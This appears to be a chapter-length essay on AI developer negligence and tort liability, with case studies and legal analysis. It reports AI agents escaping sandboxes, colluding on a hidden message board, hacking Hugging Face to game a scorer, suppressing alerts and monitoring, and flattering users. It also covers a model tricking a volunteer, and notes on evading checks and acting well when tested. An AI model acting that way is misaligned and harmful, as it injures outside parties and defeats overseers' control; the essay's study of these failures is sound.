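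Some organisations also have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicts. Air traffic controllers, for example, manage a complex and dangerous system with very few disasters. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, and their staff investigate small irregularities as possible warnings. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people who use AI for high-risk work need organisations like these. AI companies could adopt the same habit, but their technology changes much faster than air traffic control does.

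### How much recorded AI harm was unintended?

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025. Hoffmann uses it to identify six ways AI leads to harm.

| Mechanism | Who intends harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | An app makes fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | The user | Criminals use a chatbot to write malicious software |
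| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Someone tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | Nobody | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | A driver takes over from the autopilot too late |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Scheduling software works as designed but leaves staff with erratic hours |

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, with some involving more than one. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, and most incidents were unintended. In 48 cases she could not tell whether the developer had built a system to do harm or a user had misused an ordinary one.

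This is good evidence that AI often does harm without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence about carelessness, because Hoffmann has no separate category for negligence. She notes that many incidents fall between deliberate harm and harm that nobody could foresee, and that outsiders seldom know enough about a company's decisions to place them. She therefore counts harm as unintended unless there is evidence that it was deliberate, which may overstate the unintended share.

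She also reasons that an AI failure means either that existing safety practices are not good enough or that companies don't apply them properly. The 89 failures therefore probably include both blameless accidents and negligence, in unknown proportions.

The database depends on journalists, so it contains too many striking or topical cases. Gradual harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely appear in it. It also doesn't record the tasks that went well, so nobody can use it to check a rate like the one in a million assumed above. The number of incidents could rise every year because more people use AI, even if each use became safer.

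### What if the AI itself has a harmful aim?

The phrase "without ill intent" is harder to apply if an AI agent pursues a harmful aim of its own. For example, an agent might find that it can finish a task more easily by taking over other people's computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an agent could do this without being hostile or conscious, because control over resources is useful for many different goals.

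An AI agent's aim doesn't excuse its developer's carelessness, just as a zookeeper who leaves a tiger's gate open is negligent whatever the tiger intends. If the developer had publicly warned about the behaviour that caused the harm, it can hardly claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable, and it may have been reckless rather than negligent.

However, the agent's aim affects which precautions work. The calculation above treats harmful actions as random slips, each with the same chance of being caught. An agent with an aim may keep trying different routes until one succeeds. If a check stops 99% of attempts and the agent makes 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The agent might also behave well whenever it detects a test. A developer that measures its checks only against ordinary mistakes could badly overestimate how well they work.

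### When is misuse also the developer's fault?

A careless developer can also give malicious people the means to do harm. Manufacturers have long had a reason to call such harm misuse, since doing so puts the blame on the user. Kroll and colleagues recall that early factory owners and machine designers blamed workers for injuries. Engineers later learned to design machines that would not run until the worker had taken the necessary safety step. Kroll and colleagues think companies repeat the old mistake with AI when they expect a nurse to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice and then blame the nurse for missing it.

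Unlike that nurse, a fraudster or a terrorist intends harm, but the developer may still have been careless. A shop that sells kitchen knives isn't negligent when a customer stabs someone, but a quarry that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed is negligent when a thief uses them to kill someone. The quarry could have foreseen the theft and prevented it with a lock.

AI developers are seldom in such a clear position. Hoffmann points out that a model cannot tell why someone wants an email written, so a filter that blocks fraudulent emails will probably block some honest ones too. A model that nobody could misuse would often be of little use to anyone. A criminal's use of a model therefore doesn't show that its developer was negligent. Negligence depends on whether the developer ignored a likely and serious misuse that it could have made much harder at a reasonable cost. If it did, the misuse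 is both a crime and a failure of care, and catching the criminal will not fix the developer's safeguards.

### Are the most reckless developers too incompetent to be dangerous?

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses examples to argue that a company careless enough to cause a disaster can still be competent enough to build something powerful. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants in very competitive industries. In July 2025 xAI won a contract from the US Defense Department while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

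These examples were easy to find because the companies survived, and firms ruined by carelessness are easier to forget. Volkswagen also deceived regulators on purpose, which is not carelessness. But Boeing and NASA show that a highly skilled organization can still neglect safety. NASA launched Challenger less than 17 years after it first put people on the Moon.

Carelessness can spoil a company's own work. A developer that trains its models on badly prepared data, for example, will probably end up with weaker ones. But carelessness about harm to other people doesn't weaken a company's models, and it may even save time and money. An incompetent company can also download someone else's capable model and give it access to systems the model should not control. Even simple AI can do damage when used carelessly. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable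 a model is.

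## Which AI failures have been traced to carelessness?

Investigators, companies or people suing them have described the decisions that came before the harm in a few AI failures. For each, we can ask what happened, which precaution was missing, whether anyone knew of the danger, how bad the damage was, and whether rivalry contributed. An independent investigator's finding is stronger evidence than a plaintiff's allegation. A company is usually reliable about the faults it admits, but it chooses what to leave out.

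### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents all downloaded software from one internal service. They began leaving each other messages there, and some found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

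The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had worked out the answers but thought OpenAI's scoring program might check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. The program did not check this, and the attack did not raise their scores.

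According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, some internal data and many passwords. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, though OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the attack's 17,600 actions failed, and that the agents ran destructive commands on Hugging Face's cloud systems only as simulations. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

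OpenAI already had a precaution that might have stopped the attack. During many training runs and most internal coding, it used automatic monitors to read models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. The company had turned off other safeguards on purpose, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can watch an agent without lowering its score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

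The choice of tasks also made trouble more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators say some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have left them out, or given the agents a way to report that a task was broken. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's public product.

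OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble long before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not get the warning to the leaders who later needed it |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents using the message board during the same type of test | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
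| 5 July | Agents had crashed the shared service and gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of passwords and access rights | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in came two weeks after the June alert. The delay did further harm because the model behind most of the attack was still in training while the message board was open. OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded some cheating of this kind, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose during one of the training runs.

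These admissions describe negligence, though perhaps not by any one person. Some staff knew about the message board and did not stop the tests, while the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand how the agents had been using it. Those leaders were in much the same position as the hypothetical manager who never opened the engineer's log. OpenAI also treated the July failure as a set of flaws to repair, much as NASA had treated its burnt seals. It blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found a new one the day after testing resumed.

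The New York Times has reported a more serious allegation, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of its story. According to the story, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that is accurate, the executives had heard about the risk and went ahead to meet a deadline, which is closer to recklessness than carelessness. The newspaper saw the employees' messages, but the claim that no new protections followed relies on the employees' account.

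A release date is limited evidence of rivalry, because companies set deadlines to please customers and investors as well as to beat competitors. Also, the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI announced that it was responsible the following day.

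We can't tell from METR's investigation how careless OpenAI was. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, studying what the agents did during a period OpenAI chose. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR's remit didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. The findings about the agents are therefore independent, but what we know about the people in charge of them comes mostly from admissions and allegations.

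After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In June the on-call staff had seen no need to stop. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

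### Similar mistakes at Anthropic and a government institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three cases, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the machines online when setting up the tests.

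Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection. Either could have found the mistake by checking the connection before the tests or watching the records as the tests ran, but neither did so thoroughly enough. The lapse was simpler than OpenAI's because the models did not have to get past any barrier to get out.

One model stole passwords from a company that shared a name with the model's fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used information it obtained to enter a security company's network. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The first two victims that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the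 intrusions.

Anthropic later corrected this account. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The company had also called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were not. It now considers them reckless, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. This is a judgment about the models' conduct and doesn't establish how careful the company was.

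When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the old records, the monitor missed the case of the booby-trapped package because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real. Other monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it.

Anthropic doesn't mention rivalry in either account, but this is weak evidence that rivalry played no part, because a company has little reason to volunteer it. Anthropic also says it conducts such reviews without assigning blame, a common engineering practice that encourages people to be candid. This is a good way to find faults, but outsiders learn little from it about who was careless or why.

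A better comparison is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no product to sell. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real harm. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff shut the tests down within an hour.

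AISI admits that it had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests as they ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with weaker models. The agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked a real company during a test, so AISI could probably have foreseen such behaviour. AISI's lapse suggests that an organisation can make this mistake without commercial rivals, although competition between developers may have contributed by making models improve faster than AISI updated its precautions.

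### Chatbots and vulnerable users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it would agree with almost anything. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, made them angrier and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not tested the model for flattery before release, even though flattering users was against its own guidelines for models and its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, the company released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

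This is a clear case of negligence. OpenAI knew of the danger and could easily have tested for it, and its own testers had warned it. Customer pressure is a limited safeguard here, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thinks made the flattery worse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but nobody has measured how much harm the update did in those few days. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention competitors. The company later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

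The case of Adam Raine is much graver and less settled. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update, so the update played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August. They allege that ChatGPT, running an earlier version of GPT-4o, became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations or brought in a human.

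The Raines allege in their lawsuit that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event the next day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI rushed the tests into one week. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

Even if the allegation is true, the hurry may not have caused the death. The Post described tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with building weapons. To connect the hurry to Adam's death, the Raines would need to show that a longer schedule would have included tests of long conversations with a distressed teenager, or that OpenAI dropped such tests to save time.

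On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It added parental controls the following month. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had thought about suicide before he began using it, and that it had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. No court had ruled on the Raines' claims at that point.

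The danger was foreseeable, given how many people use ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the model responded badly to only one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people every week. But it is harder to say what caused a particular death, because many people who confide in a chatbot were already in danger.

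### The Uber test car

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not sell or regulate cars, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause.

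It also blamed Uber for an inadequate safety culture. The test unit had no safety manager and no proper procedure for assessing risks. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one, although people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. Like OpenAI, Uber neglected monitoring it already had. A camera recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber also switched off the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, whenever the computer was driving. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking would have prevented the crash in most versions of the event.

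Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test unit, had also warned executives about the general danger, though not this particular failure. Five days before the crash, he emailed them that the cars were routinely getting into accidents, often because of poor driving by the backup drivers or faults in the technology. The news site The Information published his email later that year. After Herzberg's death, Uber suspended its tests, and it put a second employee back in each car before resuming them.

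The NTSB did not find that competition caused the crash. The evidence that it did is that the engineers reportedly wanted to look good beside competitors. This may explain why they wanted a smooth ride, but not why managers didn't watch the recordings, even though watching them would have taken little time.

### Boeing, where the rivalry is on record

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from outside AI of what good evidence of rivalry looks like. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul airliner. The next year American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper.

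The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both fatal crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and he judged the result would have been catastrophic.

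A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained Boeing's internal documents and reported in 2020 that the company had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus. The documents connect this pressure to simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new model required such training. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down the software, which it left out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator, which goes beyond carelessness.

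No AI case has a comparable record. The emails that the New York Times saw come closest, but they concern a release date and don't name a rival. The Raines' lawsuit does name one, and the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents that would test the claim.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Missing precaution | Did anyone know of the danger? | Damage | Evidence of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
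| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Monitoring, and stopping after warnings (admitted) | Some staff did (admitted), and executives had a warning (alleged) | Stolen code, data and passwords | A release deadline (alleged) |
| Anthropic's tests | Checking that the machines were offline (admitted) | Not of the open connection, it says | Break-ins at several organisations | None |
| AISI's tests | Live monitoring and limits on internet access (admitted) | It had accepted the risk with weaker models | No real harm found | None, and it sells nothing |
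| GPT-4o update | A test for excessive agreement (admitted) | Yes (admitted) | Unmeasured | None |
| Adam Raine | Safeguards in long conversations (partly admitted) | Yes (alleged) | One death, cause disputed | Launch moved to beat Google (alleged) |
| Uber test car | Supervision of drivers and a backup brake (found) | A manager had warned executives (reported) | One death | Some, from press accounts |
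| Boeing 737 MAX | A second sensor and pilot training (found) | Yes (found) | 346 deaths | Strong, from internal documents |

The damage in the AI cases fell far short of a catastrophe. In several, people or systems outside the developer helped limit the damage: Hugging Face noticed the intruders, a volunteer rejected the malicious code, and the public software site automatically removed the malicious package. We can't tell from these cases whether such defences would hold against a more capable system, or how often a small lapse would grow into a disaster.

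These cases are not a random sample either. A death on a public road brings in investigators, but a quiet break-in may go unnoticed. Anthropic found its earliest incident about seven months after it happened, and only because another company's failure prompted it to search its records. Developers that have not done the same may have similar incidents they don't know about. Like the AI Incident Database, these cases also leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often developers are careless.

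## Can liability for negligence make developers take more care?

California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and several other plaintiffs also want the courts to make AI developers more careful. Liability can make a company take more care before anyone gets hurt, because a company that expects to pay for harm to outsiders has a financial reason to prevent it. But negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer, and liability gives a developer little reason to take care if it expects to win in court.

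### What does an injured person have to prove?

Someone who sues for negligence must prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed them reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm.
- Damage: they suffered a loss that the law compensates.

In the hypothetical case of the agent that shut down the monitors on a hospital ward, the dead patient's family would have little trouble proving duty or damage if they sued. A firm that sells software to hospitals can foresee that a fault might injure patients, and a death is clearly a loss. They could probably prove breach too if their lawyers found the engineer's note about the untested fault.

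A duty of care is harder to establish when the loss is only financial or emotional, because American courts are reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence cases. For example, an AI agent might trick a pensioner out of his savings without physically injuring him. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to cases like this, where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

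To prove breach, the family would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. There are few agreed tests for general-purpose AI models, whereas an expert on car brakes can point to accepted designs, and the developer holds most of the records. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing a rule from the law on defective products. Under that rule, if the steering of a new car fails on its first drive, the buyer may not have to find the faulty part. Under his version, a claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach if a model's behavior had closely resembled a crime, or if the model had clearly fallen short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

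Some careful developers would probably lose under this rule, since jurors who have just heard about a death may not recognise that the developer was not to blame. But a developer could show the jury its test records, and the victim's family has no comparable evidence.

A negligence claim can fail even when the carelessness is obvious, because claimants must show that it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a developer skips a test that would have cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the disaster happens. The chance that the test would have prevented it is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. On these numbers alone, the claimants would narrowly lose, although skipping the test doubled the risk. If the test would have cut the risk to 0.5%, the chance that it would have prevented the disaster would be 75%, and they would win.

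Real cases usually have better evidence than this. Computer logs may show which fault did the damage and whether a test would have caught it. OpenAI itself estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which would help anyone trying to prove causation in that case. Proving what led to a suicide is much harder.

Finally, nobody can claim damages for a near miss. The UK's AI Security Institute admitted that its monitoring was inadequate, but it found no real harm, so there was apparently nobody to compensate. This weakens the deterrent against rare disasters, because a developer whose carelessness creates a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

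### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

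B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce the chance of harm without removing it, so P here should be the reduction. Suppose a $5 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $10 million.

The test costs half of that, so skipping it is negligent.

Now suppose the test also delays the release by six weeks, and the developer loses $50 million of sales to a rival. If the court counts those sales, the burden is $55 million and skipping the test is no longer negligent. If courts accept lost sales as an excuse, the legal standard of care falls as competition gets fiercer, and two evenly matched developers could each justify skipping the test by citing the sales they would lose to the other.

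There is a good economic reason not to count the developer's losses in full. Its rival gains most of what it loses. Customers lose only the difference in value between the two products for six weeks, plus the trouble of switching. If customers' losses come to $2 million, the total burden on everyone is $7 million, which is still less than the $10 million saved.

A court should count real losses from delay, though. If no rival offered anything similar, and hospitals would have used the model to diagnose patients, six weeks of worse diagnoses would be such a loss. Testing may also protect customers and the public less than it seems to, because customers may switch to an equally dangerous model from a rival that tests nothing.

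The developer would count the lost sales even if the court ignored them. It would compare the $55 million cost of testing with the damages it expected to pay if it didn't test, at most 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the test and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Liability would change its decision only if the damages were much higher or if the rival had to test as well.

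The formula also requires numbers that nobody has. If the test reduced the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $1 million on average, less than its $5 million cost. No expert could reliably tell a court which figure was right for a new model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the two sides disagree about than for settling the disagreement. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done instead of having them apply the formula.

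### Could liability ease a race?

Liability can affect all the competitors in a country at once. In the first game from the RAND report, a player gains 1 by racing if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. Suppose the players are two companies under the same law, and a company that races can expect to pay damages worth 1.5. A company now loses 0.5 by racing if its rival holds back and gains 0.5 if its rival races, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If expected damages are above 2, each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

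The companies would not have to trust each other's promises or negotiate a common speed, so they would avoid the antitrust trouble that an agreement to slow down can cause. Each could expect its rival to do the $5 million test, because its rival's lawyers would read the same court decisions. A company that did the test would then avoid much of the $50 million in lost sales, because its rival's product would be late too.

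Medicine offers some evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits changes behaviour. In 2019 the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where serving soldiers could not sue for malpractice. Doctors there gave patients who could not sue about 5% less care, with no measurable harm. Liability therefore led doctors to provide more care, but the extra care doesn't seem to have made patients safer. AI developers might likewise respond with more paperwork and warnings rather than better precautions.

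### What if the whole industry is careless?

Courts often judge a company by what others in its trade do, which would be little help if every developer had skipped the same precaution. But American judges have long refused to treat custom as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that tugs commonly had no radio, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

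Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. A court could treat the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of reasonable practice even though no law requires developers to follow it. This is plausible, but voluntary standards can also help the industry. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to develop safety standards together, and if those standards are weak, a developer could cite them to show that it had acted reasonably.

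The tugboat case was also easier than most AI cases will be, because radios were cheap and well understood. In the Hugging Face attack, the closest equivalent to a radio is monitoring the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI already did this for most of its internal coding, so a court could find that these tests lacked a precaution the company already used elsewhere.

A company's own safety policy can serve as evidence too. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Using such policies as evidence makes promises riskier to break, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

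### Losses that no company could pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has, and its shareholders normally don't have to pay the rest. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $10 billion to society. But a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it went public, would save at most 0.1% of its value, or $1.5 billion, in expected damages. If the disaster also destroyed the company's share price, leaving only its cash to pay damages ($131 billion in Anthropic's case), the saving would be $131 million. For a start-up worth $1 billion, it would be at most $1 million. Liability therefore has the least effect on small companies that could cause enormous harm, including those that download a powerful model they did not build.

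If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed most people, nobody would pay damages. To deal with this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Near misses would then serve as useful warnings, provided they did some damage. But the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. For a break-in that did $5 million of damage, that would normally limit them to about $45 million, which is very little for a frontier developer.

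Liability can ease a race between two Californian companies, but it does much less about a race between the United States and China. A Chinese company that sells its models in the United States can be liable there, but an American claimant may struggle to collect if the company has no property in the country. Collecting from a developer that only publishes its weights for free could be harder still, and foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits. Other democracies may have less strict rules. Kierans and colleagues note that the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

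### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Claimants don't have to prove that the developer was careless, which is a large advantage when the developer holds all the records. They must still prove that they were harmed and that the developer caused it.

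Strict liability also changes who pays for accidents that care can't prevent. In the earlier example, the test still leaves a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, which is an expected cost of $10 million. Victims bear that cost under negligence, but the developer bears it under strict liability and so has to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all. Courts in negligence cases usually look at how carefully someone did something and rarely at whether they should have done it.

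Ramakrishnan mostly prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits that developers don't get paid for. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million and gives other people $100 million of benefits for free, but causes $50 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society gains $70 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $30 million by releasing it, so it wouldn't. If the free benefits were worth only $10 million, the release would do more harm than good. Strict liability would still prevent it, while negligence would let a careful developer go ahead. The better rule depends on whether the unpaid benefits or the unavoidable harms are larger, and people disagree about which is larger for the most powerful models.

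Companies that can't pay in full may also take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the better test costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%, but the developer could pay only $600 million in damages. Under strict liability, testing lowers its expected damages by 1.5% of $600 million, or $9 million, so it skips the test. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it tests. If it doesn't, claimants would win after any disaster, because there is a 75% chance that the test would have prevented it. Skipping the test would therefore carry expected damages of 2% of $600 million, or $12 million, so the developer runs it. This advantage disappears if courts can tell which disasters the test would have prevented.

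### Mandatory insurance

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a powerful model. Victims would then be more likely to be compensated. An insurer with its own money at stake might also inspect the developer and charge it more for poor precautions, so the developer would pay for carelessness even before an accident.

Car insurers can charge careful drivers less because they have records of millions of crashes. Insurers have no such records for AI catastrophes. If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and a developer with insurance may then take less care than one without it. Independent audits could help, since an insurer could base its prices on what the auditors find.

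No insurer could cover the largest losses either. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most that the industry's insurance can provide. The cap is now about $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Victims of a moderate accident can expect quick payment, but after a very large one, the victims or the taxpayer would bear most of the cost.

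Kierans and colleagues suggest that a government could offer AI developers a cap on their liability if they met demanding safety standards and were certified by a federal body. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, as well as on whether they meet the legal minimum. Developers might gladly accept the offer, but a cap weakens their financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so the public would gain only if certification was strict enough to make up for that weaker incentive.

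They also point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for what an intruder does if its security was inadequate, and argue that AI developers should likewise be liable for misuse. The comparison is convincing when someone steals a model from a poorly guarded data centre. It is less convincing when an ordinary customer misuses a model, because a power station sells electricity and keeps the uranium, while an AI developer lets customers use the dangerous technology itself.

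### The case against relying on lawsuits

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but doesn't want it to be the main protection against harm from AI. He worries most that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that studies a danger and writes down what it finds makes the danger foreseeable and creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these dangers, because outsiders know little about unreleased models. He concludes that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse".

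California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a developer might worry about publishing safety findings. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as well as its published research on why more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Lawyers for a competitor might well advise the company not to publish anything similar.

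Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that good records protect responsible developers by showing they took care. Both arguments can be right, because whether records help or hurt a company depends on whether it turns out to have been careful. But a developer doesn't know beforehand what an investigation will find. A law could help by requiring every developer to investigate and report, so that none could gain by staying ignorant.

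Lawsuits can also take years, while developers replace their models every few months, so a judgment may concern practices the industry has already abandoned. And courts normally award damages only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

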